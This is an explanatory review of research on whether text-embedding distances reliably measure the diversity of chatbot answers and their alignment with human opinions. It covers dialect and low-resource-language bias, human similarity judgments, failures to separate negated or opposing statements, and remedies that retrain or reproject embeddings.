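Evaluators rarely compare single words, but frequency bias could still affect scores for whole groups of people. Suppose two groups hold the same mix of opinions, but the second writes in a dialect that is rare in the embedding model's training data. Suppose also that the embeddings of any two answers in the common dialect have a cosine of 0.8, and that the model adds a perpendicular vector of length 1 to the embedding of every answer in the rare dialect.

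Two answers in the rare dialect now have a cosine of (0.8 + 1)/2 = 0.90, so the distance between them falls from 0.20 to 0.10 and the group looks half as diverse. An answer in the rare dialect and one in the common dialect have a cosine of 0.8/√2 = 0.57, so the distance between them rises from 0.20 to 0.43. A chatbot that writes in the common dialect would look further from the rare-dialect group than from the common-dialect group, even if it matched both groups' opinions equally well.

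Word frequency could affect scores that use embeddings to sort written answers into categories, and transport costs between free texts. It wouldn't affect a score like OpinionQA's, which doesn't use embeddings. Word-level bias can affect BERTScore more directly, because BERTScore measures the similarity of two texts by comparing the embeddings of their individual words.

### Low-resource languages

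In *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations*, Meyer and Buys (2026) ran sentences in 30 languages through nine open language models and measured the average cosine similarity between the vectors of random tokens. In the final layer of every model, languages with less training text tended to have higher average similarity. The rank correlation between the amount of training text and average similarity was −0.95 in one version of Llama but only −0.25 in the largest Gemma model, and some of Gemma's earlier layers had the opposite pattern. Amharic didn't fit the trend, which Meyer and Buys attribute to its script, because it was the only language not written in the Latin alphabet. These results are for token vectors inside chatbot-style models, so they don't establish how a text-embedding model would score whole answers.

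*Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* (Han, Moon and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence for a diversity score. It used a model that embeds images and captions together to compute the mean pairwise distance among 3,600 captions in each of 11 languages. The captions described the same images in every language, so their content should have been about equally varied. The table gives six of the languages, with the share of images for which the model picked a correct caption in a separate test on 1,000 images.

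| Language | Correct caption picked | Mean pairwise distance |
|---|---|---|
| German | 86.5% | 0.71 |
| English | 69.4% | 0.58 |
| Bengali | 64.7% | 0.65 |
| Telugu | 44.3% | 0.54 |
| Filipino | 39.9% | 0.43 |
| Swahili | 22.1% | 0.38 |

The Swahili captions look about half as diverse as the German ones. Bengali is also low-resource but looks more diverse than English, so the amount of data can't be the whole explanation. How well the model handles a language predicts its measured diversity better. Across all 11 languages, the two columns have a rank correlation of about 0.85, which suggests that Swahili's measured diversity is lower partly because the model doesn't distinguish Swahili captions well. Real differences in how people wrote the captions could also contribute.

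*Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra, 2026) reports an even more extreme case. In a multilingual model often used for BERTScore, the average cosine similarity between texts in the same language was above 0.99 for both Hausa and Fongbe. The three best systems for Hausa were almost impossible to tell apart by BERTScore, with scores of 0.876, 0.877 and 0.878. But plain language models often place all their vectors close together, so without the same model's average for English, this is weak evidence that rarity in the training data causes the high similarities.

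By contrast, *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 languages using a modern text-embedding model and found almost no correlation (0.02) between a language's resources and the measured similarity of people's answers. However, Basque was the only truly low-resource language in the comparison.

### Dialects and whole texts

Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, tested EmbeddingGemma, a text-embedding model from Google, on tweets in African American Vernacular English and human rewrites in Standard American English. The average cosine similarity between a tweet and its rewrite was 0.92, compared with 0.41 for unrelated documents. Between sentences and the versions a program had converted into five dialects, it was above 0.98. Elle also found that, across the different kinds of rewriting, texts that were less predictable to a language model did not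 get lower similarity scores.

This is reassuring for research that checks whether two texts are about the same thing, but less so for opinion research, because a distance of 0.08 is as large as the typical variation within one subject in *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*. If EmbeddingGemma behaved similarly, changing the dialect of an answer could move it about as far as changing the opinion it expresses.

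Frequency can also distort embeddings of whole texts when they come from a language model without further training. *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that the tokens closest to such embeddings were mostly common ones with little meaning, such as "the" and commas. Removing the directions most associated with common tokens raised the average benchmark score for all three models tested, in one case from 46.0 to 52.6. Removing dimensions at random lowered the scores. Contrastive training may fix much of this distortion, so the result applies mainly to embeddings that haven't had it.

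The link between word frequency and alignment scores appears to be untested, but a study of text length offers a good way to test it. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) re-examined Liu's earlier finding that conservative comments on Reddit had become more alike after late 2022, relative to liberal ones. They replaced every comment with a random one of similar length, from any group and any month. This preserved only the lengths, but still reproduced 81% of the difference between the groups. When they compared only comments of similar length, the difference was no longer significant.

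An evaluator could do the same for frequency by replacing each answer with a random one whose words are about equally common. If the replacements reproduced most of the gap between two groups, differences in opinion would be a poor explanation for it. Elle's paired tweets would allow an even simpler check, because the two versions of each tweet should express the same opinion. If the dialect versions had a lower mean pairwise distance than the standard ones, the embedding would probably be understating the diversity of people who write in that dialect.

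## Do embedding distances agree with people's judgments of similarity?

Embedding distances agree fairly well with people's ratings of how similar two sentences are, and the best models match those ratings about as closely as another person does. They agree much less well on whole answers to the same prompt, which evaluators of alignment and diversity usually compare. People also disagree with one another about longer texts, so someone has to decide whose judgment an embedding should match.

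### How people judge similarity

The cosine of two embeddings doesn't depend on which text comes first, but people's judgments of similarity can. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, gave two groups of 77 Israeli students the same 21 pairs of countries in opposite orders. For example, one group rated how similar Poland was to the USSR, and the other rated how similar the USSR was to Poland. On average, ratings were higher when the less prominent country came first. When Tversky asked 69 other students which wording they preferred, 66 chose "North Korea is similar to Red China" over the reverse.

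Tversky explained this by treating each object as a set of features:

similarity of a to b = θ f(shared) − α f(only in a) − β f(only in b)

Here f measures how prominent a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights. People focus on the item the question names first, so α is larger than β. Suppose the features two countries share have a prominence of 8, the smaller country's other features have a prominence of 4, and the larger country's other features have a prominence of 10. With θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the similarity of the smaller country to the larger is 8 − 2 − 2.5 = 3.5, while the similarity of the larger to the smaller is 8 − 5 − 1 = 2.

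If the question is instead how similar two things are to each other, α and β should be equal and the asymmetry disappears. Tversky accepted symmetry as a useful approximation in many contexts. Symmetry is probably good enough for a diversity score, which treats both texts in a pair alike, but it is more doubtful when an evaluator asks whether a model's short answer resembles a person's long one.

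People can judge one pair to be both more similar and more different than another, which is hard to reconcile with any single distance. Tversky asked one group of students which of two pairs of countries was more similar, and another group which was more different. In the first group, 67% chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal as more similar, and in the second, 70% chose them as more different. The students knew more about the two Germanys, so they could think of both more shared features and more differences. A diversity score based on 1 minus similarity can't reproduce this result, because it always makes the more similar pair the less different one. Such cases may be unusual, though. When Tversky collected ratings of similarity and difference for 21 pairs of countries, the two correlated at −0.98.

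Tversky also reported that similarity judgments depend on the other options. When students chose which of Sweden, Poland and Hungary was most similar to Austria, 49% chose Sweden and 36% Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, 14% chose Sweden and 60% Hungary. A fixed distance can't reproduce this reversal because it would rank Sweden and Hungary the same way both times.

A simpler possible explanation is that Norway took votes from Sweden, since the two together got 40%, not far below the 49% Sweden got when it was the only Nordic option. To test this, Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, repeated Tversky's experiments with larger samples and a preregistered plan. They found an average effect of 4.75 percentage points. They then had participants rank all the options, so that a new option couldn't split another's vote, and found no sign of a remaining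 effect. FORRT's *Features of similarity*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists the remaining effect as 0.41% and the outcome as mixed. The Austria example is therefore weak evidence against fixed distances.

People can change what they compare when told to. Tversky's examples include comparing English and French "with respect to sound", and a pear and an apple with respect to taste. Instructions to raters are the most important kind of context for an evaluator, because they determine what an embedding has to match.

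One of Tversky's objections to geometric models of similarity doesn't apply to cosine distance (1 minus cosine). He objected that ordinary distances obey the triangle inequality, so the distance between two things can't be greater than the sum of their distances to a third, but people's judgments of similarity can break this rule. For example, Jamaica is close to Cuba geographically and Cuba was close to Russia politically, but Jamaica and Russia had little in common. Cosine distance can break the rule too. If three vectors point at 0°, 45° and 90°, the middle vector is 0.29 from each of the others, but those two are 1 apart.

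### Rated pairs of sentences

Researchers usually test embeddings on pairs of sentences that people have rated for similarity, often from 0 to 5. They compute the cosine for each pair and report the rank correlation with the ratings, which depends only on the order of the pairs. If three pairs have ratings of 5, 3 and 0, cosines of 0.91, 0.90 and 0.89 give a perfect correlation. A high correlation therefore doesn't show that the gaps between cosines match the gaps between ratings, and mean pairwise distance depends on the gaps between cosines.

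*HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2025) tested people on a standard embedding benchmark to find out how good a given score is. It scored people and 13 embedding models against the benchmark's own labels, using small samples from 16 datasets that cover sentence similarity, classification, clustering and the ranking of search results. People averaged 77.6 out of 100 and the best model averaged 80.1.

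On the four English sets of sentence pairs, the average rank correlation, multiplied by 100, was 83.1 for people and 88.5 for the best model. The gap depended heavily on the dataset:

| Dataset | People (95% interval) | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| STS12 | 91.2 (84.9 to 94.9) | 92.0 |
| STSBenchmark | 80.4 (67.7 to 88.4) | 90.9 |
| SICK-R | 82.7 (69.4 to 90.5) | 94.1 |
| STS22, English | 78.4 (59.0 to 89.2) | 82.9 |
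| STS22, Arabic | 67.6 (41.7 to 83.3) | 40.9 |
| STS22, Russian | 58.7 (28.8 to 78.2) | 69.5 |

The model column shows the score of the best of the 13 models on each dataset, which slightly favors the models. But even MiniLM, the small model that Su and colleagues used in their diversity benchmark, scored 81.8 on STSBenchmark, about the same as people. People did better than the best model on the Arabic dataset, but that result rests on one annotator and 30 pairs, and the bottom of the interval is barely above the model's score.

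A model that scores higher than people on these tests doesn't necessarily measure similarity better. In the Russian set, some pairs of texts are labeled identical in meaning even though one adds background that the other lacks. For example, one text reports that a company announced its earnings, and the other also gives the amount and the reasons. El Assadi and colleagues found that their annotator gave such pairs a middling score, and they consider the labels wrong. But the original labelers may have rated whether the texts report the same event, while the annotator rated whether they contain the same information. The original rating instructions aren't public for many of the benchmark's datasets, so the researchers wrote their own from the papers that introduced the datasets.

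### Whole answers to the same prompt

Sentence benchmarks contain pairs on many subjects, so a model can score fairly well just by recognizing the subject. Two answers to the same prompt are harder to compare because they nearly always share a subject. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this harder case in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* before measuring how alike current language models are.

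Eight fluent English speakers from a university community rated the similarity of 90 pairs of AI answers to open-ended prompts, with three people rating each pair. The scale ran from 1, for answers that could hardly differ more given the prompt, to 5, for answers that were almost the same. In the first round, the annotators gave an overall impression. A day later, they rated the same pairs separately for meaning and form. Meaning covered the main points, recommendations and information, regardless of length, layout or wording. Form covered appearance, structure, sentence construction and tone, regardless of content.

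The cosine similarity between whole-answer embeddings from Alibaba's Qwen3-Embedding-8B had a rank correlation of 0.417 with average ratings of similarity in meaning. Its correlation with ratings of similarity in form was 0.140, which was not statistically significant. In one pair with a cosine similarity of 0.852, both answers explained what a linear graph is. One correctly stated that the two endpoints have one connection each, but the other gave every point two connections, which describes a loop and contradicts its own example. The pair's average similarity ratings were 3 for meaning, 1 for form and 2 overall.

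The same embedding model did better when Qiu and colleagues used it on one sentence at a time. Their method finds the most similar sentence in answer B for each sentence in answer A and averages those cosines to get P. It does the same from B to A to get R, and combines the two:

score = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose answer A has two sentences whose best matches in answer B score 0.9 and 0.5, so their average, P, is 0.7. If B has three sentences whose best matches in A score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, then their average, R, is 0.6 and the overall score is 0.65. A point that appears in only one answer lowers the score because it has no good match. If a single vector represents each whole answer, the same point may barely affect the measured similarity.

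Sentence matching had a correlation of 0.606 with judged meaning. BLEU and ROUGE-L, two older measures that count overlapping words, reached 0.538 and 0.525. With 90 pairs, the 95% intervals are roughly 0.23 to 0.57 for the whole-answer embedding and 0.46 to 0.72 for sentence matching. The gap between these two methods is less likely to be chance than the overlapping intervals suggest, because both scored the same pairs and their scores tend to rise and fall together. The word-overlap measures' advantage over the whole-answer embedding is smaller and could easily be chance, but the modern embedding still did no better than counting shared words.

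People judged overall similarity by both meaning and form. Meaning mattered more. Its correlation with the overall rating was 0.714 after controlling for form, while the correlation for form was 0.326 after controlling for meaning. The form ratings depended largely on visible features, above all whether both answers used lists. Qiu and colleagues also took three pairs of answers with dissimilar content and gave both answers in each pair the same kinds of headings, bullet points, openings and closings. Annotators rated these pairs as less similar in meaning than ordinary dissimilar pairs, but at least as similar overall.

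The researchers had also edited some of the 90 main pairs to add variety in form without changing the content. This helps separate form from content, but the results may not carry over exactly to unedited answers. If answers with different content usually look different too, an embedding that tracks only content would match form ratings better on ordinary answers than it did here. The sample also left out the most and least similar 5% of pairs, which probably lowered the correlations somewhat.

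A low correlation with form is acceptable if the evaluator wants to measure content. The 0.417 is more worrying for that purpose, because it is a correlation with ratings from people who were trying to judge only meaning.

### Picking the odd one out

Ratings from 1 to 5 are hard to give consistently, because people have to decide for themselves how different a 2 is from a 3. Nam, Langlois and colleagues (2026), in *IDEAlign*, avoided this by showing experts three texts and asking which was the most different. The texts were teachers' and language models' comments on students' work, and the experts compared them on a specific criterion, such as what change the feedback asked the student to make. Ten experienced maths educators completed 640 of these tasks on comments about pupils' mathematical reasoning, and seven English teachers completed 458 on essay feedback.

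An embedding gives similarities between pairs, so the researchers had to convert these into a choice. For texts A, B and C, the formula they used reduces to

P(A is the odd one out) = sim(B, C) / [ sim(A, B) + sim(A, C) + sim(B, C) ]

They compared these probabilities with the experts' choices using the Hellinger distance, where 0 is a perfect match. The table shows some of their results, including a uniform guess that gives each text a one-in-three chance.

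| Method | Maths reasoning | Essay feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 0.650 | 0.493 |
| OpenAI's ada embedding | 0.650 | 0.482 |
| Word overlap (BLEU) | 0.650 | 0.449 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.541 | 0.374 |

The embedding was no better than guessing on maths and barely better on essays. The other embedding models among the 16 tested were also close to guessing on the maths data. GPT-4.1, a language model that was asked the experts' question directly, did best, but it matched the experts' majority choice on only 71% of the easy maths tasks and 44% of the hard ones, where guessing would get 33%.

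The conversion formula may make the embeddings look worse than they are. Suppose A and B have a cosine of 0.85, C has a cosine of 0.75 with each of them, and every expert chooses C as the odd one out. The cosines also point to C, but the formula gives C a probability of only 0.36. The resulting Hellinger distance is 0.63, hardly better than the 0.65 for guessing. An embedding whose cosines all fall in a narrow range could therefore match the experts every time and still score about as badly as chance.

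Two other results suggest that the narrow range of cosines isn't the whole explanation. Nam and colleagues also tried removing the directions in which the embeddings varied most, which should widen the range, but the maths results were still close to guessing. On the maths data, the embeddings' similarity scores also had no significant correlation with those of the language-model judge, which partly agreed with the experts'. A narrow range wouldn't by itself cause that. The embeddings probably missed much of what the experts cared about, but we can't tell how much from the distances in the table.

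Writing style may be one reason. Nam and colleagues rewrote two of the maths comments in a more formal style without changing their content. Similarity scores rose by between 17% and 82% in five embedding models, but changed by no more than 5% with the language-model judges. The test used only two comments, and a small increase looks large as a percentage when the original cosine is small. Still, the judges were told to ignore style and the embedding models weren't, and being able to take such instructions is a real advantage.

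Embedding models sometimes judge similarity better than language models do. On the six sets of sentence pairs in the study by El Assadi and colleagues, the best embedding model averaged 77.1, people averaged 76.5, and the best of nine language models averaged 75.0. Language models seem to help most as judges when the texts share a subject and the evaluator can specify which differences matter.

### Judging the diversity of a whole set

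A diversity score could agree with people even if many of the individual distances were wrong, because errors can cancel out in an average. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025) tested 12 diversity measures on sets of sentences from a task in which a model writes something plausible using given words, such as "dog", "walk" and "park". GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, rated the sets from 1 to 5, and the paper checked whether each measure agreed with GPT-4o about which set was more diverse.

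On sets written by GPT-4-turbo, the Vendi Score with embeddings agreed with GPT-4o on 80.7% of pairs, and the average cosine between sentences agreed on 76.9%. Self-BLEU, which measures overlap in wording, agreed on only 48.4%, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend measures based on content.

Much of this lead comes from the half of the comparison that used sets the researchers had deliberately spoiled, by shuffling words or asking for nonsense. Self-BLEU treats scrambled sentences as very diverse because they share few phrases, and it agreed with GPT-4o on only 28% of the pairs in this half. On well-written sets it agreed on 73.5%, slightly more than the 72.3% for average cosine. The Vendi Score with embeddings still led on these sets, at 80.2%. On well-written sets from the two other models tested, average cosine beat self-BLEU by 3 and 8 percentage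 points.

Relying on GPT-4o is a bigger concern. It was told not to count nonsense as diversity, so the poor result for self-BLEU on spoiled sentences partly reflects that instruction. To check the ratings, five people with linguistic training compared 70 pairs of well-written sets, and GPT-4o's ratings matched theirs 80.6% of the time on average. This check did not include the spoiled sets.

If a measure and GPT-4o agree on about 80% of pairs, and GPT-4o and a person also agree on about 80%, the measure and the person could agree on anywhere from about 60% to 100%. They would agree on about 68% if their disagreements with GPT-4o were unrelated. Many of the well-written sets in the study contained obvious paraphrases. The study is therefore good evidence that embeddings can recognize such paraphrases as repetition, but weaker evidence that they rank sets of ordinary answers as people would.

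### When people disagree

The five people in that study agreed with one another only moderately, with a kappa of 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Qiu and colleagues used a similar measure, Krippendorff's alpha, and found that their annotators agreed less about similarity in meaning (0.33), which embeddings are supposed to capture, than about similarity in form (0.61).

Disagreement limits how well any measure can do, but it doesn't explain the low score for embeddings. Two annotators' meaning ratings had an average correlation of 0.445. A standard formula puts the reliability of an average over three such people at

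3 × 0.445 / (1 + 2 × 0.445) = 0.71

The highest correlation that a perfect measure could expect is roughly the square root of this, 0.84. The whole-answer embedding reached half of that.

Each annotator rated three pairs a second time with the answers swapped. They gave the same meaning rating in 19 of 24 cases and never changed it by more than one point. Some may have remembered their first rating, but their disagreements with each other look more like steady differences in what they think makes two answers alike than carelessness.

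When raters judge similarity by different criteria, their average rating depends on how many of them use each criterion. Suppose two answers recommend the same laptop for different reasons, and two others recommend different laptops for the same reasons. Raters who care about the recommendation rate the first pair's similarity 4 and the second's 2. Raters who care about the reasoning do the opposite. With three raters of each kind, both pairs average 3, although no rater thinks they are equally similar. With four of the first kind and two of the second, the averages are 3.3 and 2.7, so an embedding that tracks recommendations agrees with the averages. If the researcher had recruited two of the first kind and four of the second, the same embedding would disagree with them.

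El Assadi and colleagues found an extreme case when two annotators sorted 30 academic papers into groups. The annotators agreed no more often than chance would predict, because a paper could fit several groups. For example, one on learning from sound and video could go with computer vision, machine learning or audio processing. The best embedding model scored 84.6 on this task and people scored 49.2. The correct labels were the papers' arXiv categories, so the model was better at reproducing those categories, and a person who grouped papers sensibly by some other principle would have lost points.

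Some evidence suggests that judgments of similarity differ between cultures. Evers and Lakens obtained the data from an earlier study in which Chinese and Australian participants chose which drawn face was most like a neutral one. Across two versions of the task, 13 of 60 Chinese participants picked a particular frowning face, compared with 27 of 65 Australians. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the task used drawings and each person made only one choice. Tversky's theory would also predict differences between groups, since the asymmetry depends on which country people find more prominent, and that could differ between students in Israel and Korea.

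There is little direct evidence for text. Nam and colleagues worked with experts to define what counted as similar, and argue that the right criteria can vary between tasks even within maths education. But all their judges were experienced teachers, so we can't tell from the results whether other people would have chosen differently. The annotators in El Assadi and colleagues' study were co-authors of the paper, all men aged 20 to 35 with experience in language technology. An evaluator who wants to compare a model with a whole country's opinions would need ratings from a much broader group. Reporting the embedding's agreement with each subgroup separately would show whether it matches some people's sense of similarity better than others'.

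## Do embeddings keep opposing opinions apart?

Embeddings often place opposing opinions, such as "it should be legal" and "it should be illegal", very close together because the statements share a topic and most of their words. On real opinion data, the cosine similarity between a statement and something a person wrote predicts whether that person will agree with the statement better than chance, but not by much.

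### Sentences and their negations

*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) tested whether embedding models place a sentence closer to its negation or to its partner in a pair that people had rated for similarity. A program negated the first sentence of each pair, for example turning "The horse is white" into "The horse is not white".

When people rated the partner as very dissimilar, the negation was closer than the partner in 99% of cases. That is reasonable, since a sentence about a white horse is more related to its negation than to a sentence about taxes. But when people rated the partner as roughly similar (0.6 to 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1), the negation was closer in 52% of cases. Even when the partner was nearly a paraphrase, the negation was closer in about 23% of cases.

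One near-paraphrase pair consists of the headlines "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", which people rated 0.96 for similarity. Eight of nine embedding models gave the first headline a higher cosine with its negation than with the paraphrase, and the ninth gave both a cosine of 0.95.

Cao traces part of the problem to the rating scale, which runs from "different topics" through "roughly equivalent" to "completely equivalent" and has no level for texts that contradict each other. By that standard, a model that gives a sentence and its negation a similarity of 0.7 isn't clearly wrong, because the two differ in only one important detail. But opinion researchers usually don't want to measure that kind of similarity.

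*How Small Transformation Expose the Weakness of Semantic Similarity Measures* (Nikiema, Djiré et al., 2025) reports that, in tests on computer programs, some embeddings mistake opposites for similar content up to 99.9% of the time. The researchers changed working programs slightly so that they behaved differently, for example by swapping a plus for a minus. CodeBERT, a model for program code, gave the original and altered versions an average cosine of 0.999, and the 99.9% appears to be this average restated as an error rate. CodeBERT also gave programs that solve entirely different problems an average of 0.97, so a high cosine from this model is very weak evidence that two programs do the same thing.

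Their results for text are more useful here. They altered short programming descriptions in several ways and scored each against the original, from 0 to 1:

| Measure | Synonyms swapped in | Negated | Antonyms swapped in | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet embedding | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.03 |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.07 |
| Word overlap (TF-IDF) | 0.37 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.04 |
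| GPT-4o as judge | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

Both embeddings easily distinguish unrelated text from the original, but they barely distinguish a change that preserves the meaning from one that reverses it. With all-mpnet, the negated text even scores higher than the text with synonyms. Judging by the word-overlap scores, this may be because negation leaves most of the words in place, while swapping in synonyms doesn't. GPT-4o separates the two kinds of change well, but it puts opposites about as far from the original as unrelated text. That may not suit opinion research either, because an answer that opposes a policy is still about the policy.

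### A claimed advantage for Euclidean distance

Nikiema and colleagues also claim that switching from cosine to Euclidean distance improves results by 24% to 66% on the same embeddings. If so, an evaluator could fix much of the problem with one line of code. Their average similarity scores for CodeBERT show where the improvement comes from:

| Pair of programs | Cosine | Euclidean |
|---|---|---|
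| Same behaviour, names and layout changed | 0.998 | 0.688 |
| Same task, different programming language | 0.992 | 0.595 |
| Nearly the same text, different behaviour | 0.999 | 0.758 |
| Different problems | 0.966 | 0.331 |

The 24% and 66% drops are in the last two rows, where a good measure should give low scores. But scores also fell by 31% and 40% in the first two rows, where they should be high. Both measures rank the four kinds of pair in the same order, and the altered programs still score highest. Counting any Euclidean score above 0.7 as a match would accept the programs with changed behaviour and reject those with changed names.

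Euclidean distance and cosine always rank pairs of length-1 embeddings in the same order, so switching between them can help only by changing the gaps between scores or moving a pair across a fixed threshold. On the text embeddings tested, Euclidean distance gave opposites about the same scores as cosine, or slightly higher ones.

### Similar meaning and shared preference

Negated sentences are an artificial test because people on opposite sides of an issue rarely write nearly identical sentences. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) tests embeddings on real opinions. It distinguishes semantic similarity, which includes shared topic and wording, from preferential similarity, where a text is close to a person if that person would agree with it.

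They used 11 datasets with 1,462 participants and 3,958 statements. Five are conversations about subjects such as Brexit and universal basic income on Polis, a platform where people write short comments and vote on each other's. Three are from Remesh, a similar platform. In the other three, people wrote their views on abortion or chatbots and then rated statements written by AI.

For each person on the two voting platforms, the researchers ranked the statements that person had voted on by cosine similarity to the person's own writing, then split them into fifths. People approved of the most similar fifth 15 to 20 percentage points more often than the least similar fifth. The researchers also used all 11 datasets to form triplets, each with a person's own text, a statement the person preferred and one the person liked less. An embedding model gets a triplet right if it places the person's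 text closer to the preferred statement, so guessing would score 50%. Four widely used models scored between 58% and 65%.

Accuracy also varied a lot by subject. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large got 80% of triplets right in one abortion survey but exactly 50% in a conversation about Canadian electoral reform.

### Splitting the cosine into stance and wording

A model could do better than chance on these triplets because it picks up stance, or because people who agree tend to use similar words. Blair and colleagues separate the two by assuming that some directions in the embedding carry stance and the rest carry everything else, such as wording and style. Write a for the person's own text, p for the preferred statement and n for the other one. Put a subscript S on the stance part of each embedding and W on the rest. The two parts are perpendicular, so for embeddings of length 1

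cos(a, p) − cos(a, n) = a_S·(p_S − n_S) + a_W·(p_W − n_W)

The left side is the margin, which has to be positive for the model to get the triplet right. On the right side, the first term comes from stance and the second from wording, and cosine adds them.

For example, suppose a shared stance adds 0.1 to the cosine and an opposed stance subtracts 0.1, while similar wording adds 0.8 and different wording adds 0.5. If the preferred statement shares the person's stance and wording, and the other shares neither, their cosines are 0.9 and 0.4. The margin is 0.5, of which 0.2 comes from stance and 0.3 from wording. If instead the preferred statement uses different wording and the other uses similar wording, the cosines are 0.6 and 0.7. The margin is then −0.1, and the model picks the wrong statement.

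To create such conflicts, the researchers had GPT-4o write two versions of participants' texts, one with the same opinion in different words and one with the opposite opinion in similar words. One participant had written, "It should be legal. Religion has no place in politics". The opposite version changed "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place", and had a cosine of 0.87 with the original. A rewording that kept the opinion had a cosine of only 0.82. Opposed answers were also closer together than paraphrases in the invented sets X and Y from the diversity example.

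The table shows how often each model got the natural triplets right, and how often it got 875 of these hard ones right.

| Embedding model | Natural triplets | Hard triplets |
|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% | 48.3% |
| e5-large | 60.4% | 26.7% |
| BGE-large | 59.2% | 6.3% |
| all-mpnet | 57.8% | 8.2% |

The hard triplets don't fully support Blair and colleagues' conclusion that cosine's apparent success on natural data comes almost entirely from features that merely correlate with preference. The model in the worked example would get every hard triplet wrong, even though stance supplies 40% of its margin on the ordinary triplet. A score of 6% shows that wording outweighs stance when the two conflict this sharply, but it doesn't measure how much each contributes when they agree. Triplets in which both statements share the same number of words with the original would measure sensitivity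 to stance more directly.

Choosing another existing embedding model doesn't help much. Of the 25 that the researchers compared on natural triplets, sentence-T5-XL was the best, and the worst scored 52.7%. Two models that other researchers had built to separate opposing viewpoints or find contradictions scored 58.5% and 57.2%. The researchers also tested two models that accept written instructions, using an instruction to look for statements with the same stance and underlying values. This barely changed their scores. One scored 53.8% with both this instruction and its standard one for web search, and the other scored 52.7%, compared with 52.8% with its standard instruction for sentence similarity. Nam and colleagues' language-model judges, by contrast, could follow an instruction to ignore style.

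### Retraining on conflicting examples

The researchers' first remedy is to train on the kind of conflict that the models get wrong. They had one language model write opinions on about 2,000 political and social issues, and GPT-4o rewrite a sample of them in the same two ways. None of this training text came from the 11 datasets. For each triplet, training reduces

loss = log(1 + e^(−margin))

The researchers prove that this should make a model rely less on wording. Suppose a scorer multiplies the wording term by λ, which is 1 for ordinary cosine. If the wording term favours the wrong statement on average for any given values of the stance terms, then any λ that is at least 0 and less than 1 gives a lower expected loss than λ = 1. In the worked example, the hard triplet's margin is 0.2 − 0.3λ. Cutting λ from 1 to 0.5 raises the margin from −0.1 to 0.05 and lowers the loss from 0.74 to 0.67.

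The loss keeps falling if λ goes below 0, so a model trained for too long on these triplets would learn to treat different wording as a sign of agreement. The researchers therefore stopped early, after 46 training steps on 750 triplets for sentence-T5-XL. This raised its accuracy from 48.3% to 80.0% on hard triplets and from 65.2% to 68.6% on natural ones. The same procedure raised e5-large from 26.7% to 78.7% on hard triplets, but BGE-large reached only 32.8% and all-mpnet 27.4%. Both still rated the opposite opinion as closer in about seven out of ten hard triplets.

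Accuracy improved much less on real opinions than on hard triplets, and about half of the improvement on real opinions doesn't depend on training with triplets where wording and opinion conflict. When the researchers trained on triplets where the agreeing statement also shared the wording, accuracy on real opinions still rose to 67.0%. If every participant counts equally, retraining raised accuracy by 2.0 percentage points. It raised accuracy for 52% of participants and lowered it for 31%.

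GPT-4o sorted a sample of the remaining errors by cause. It attributed 61% to surface similarity and 21% to participants writing too little to reveal a preference, which no embedding could fix. In the Polis conversation in Bowling Green, where comments were short, the second cause accounted for 73% of the errors.

The retrained model also still places opposing statements close together. In the example about religion and politics, retraining lowered the opposing statement's cosine similarity from 0.87 to 0.79 and the agreeing statement's from 0.82 to 0.81. The agreeing statement now ranks closer, but its distance (1 minus cosine similarity) is 0.19, compared with 0.21 for the opposing statement. Mean pairwise distance would be almost the same for a set of answers that disagree as for a set of paraphrases.

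### Learning the distance from votes

The second remedy leaves the embedding model alone and learns a new distance for each topic from participants' votes. It multiplies every embedding by a matrix L that reduces it to 20 numbers, and predicts how much a person will like a statement from the squared distance between the results:

utility = −|La − Lx|²

Here a is the embedding of the person's own text and x is the embedding of the statement. The researchers choose L so that statements the person voted for are closer to their text than those they voted against. With sentence-T5-XL, this gets 77.6% of natural triplets right when tested on people whose votes weren't used to choose L. It also gets 81.1% of the hard triplets right, although none were used in training. In the religion example, the learned projection gives the agreeing statement a similarity of 0.99 and the opposing one −0.74.

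L only recombines the numbers already in the embedding, so these must contain information about stance, but everything else in the embedding outweighs it in ordinary cosine. Cao makes a similar assumption about negation and gives more weight to the dimensions that help tell a paraphrase from a negated sentence. Dimension k gets a weight proportional to e^(a·v_k), where v_k is how much more that dimension adds, on average, to the cosine with the paraphrase than to the cosine with the negation. The constant a controls how much the new distance differs from the old one. Cao advises keeping the original weights for other tasks, because a search engine still needs to find pages on both sides.

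The projection doesn't need many votes. About 50 comparisons per topic are enough to beat the retrained model, and accuracy levels off at around 1,000. Applying the projection to the retrained model's embeddings raises accuracy on hard triplets to 87.4% but hardly changes it on natural ones. Chatbot evaluators rarely have votes on the answers they compare, but they could collect 50 comparisons fairly easily. Which differences count would then depend on whom the evaluators chose to vote.

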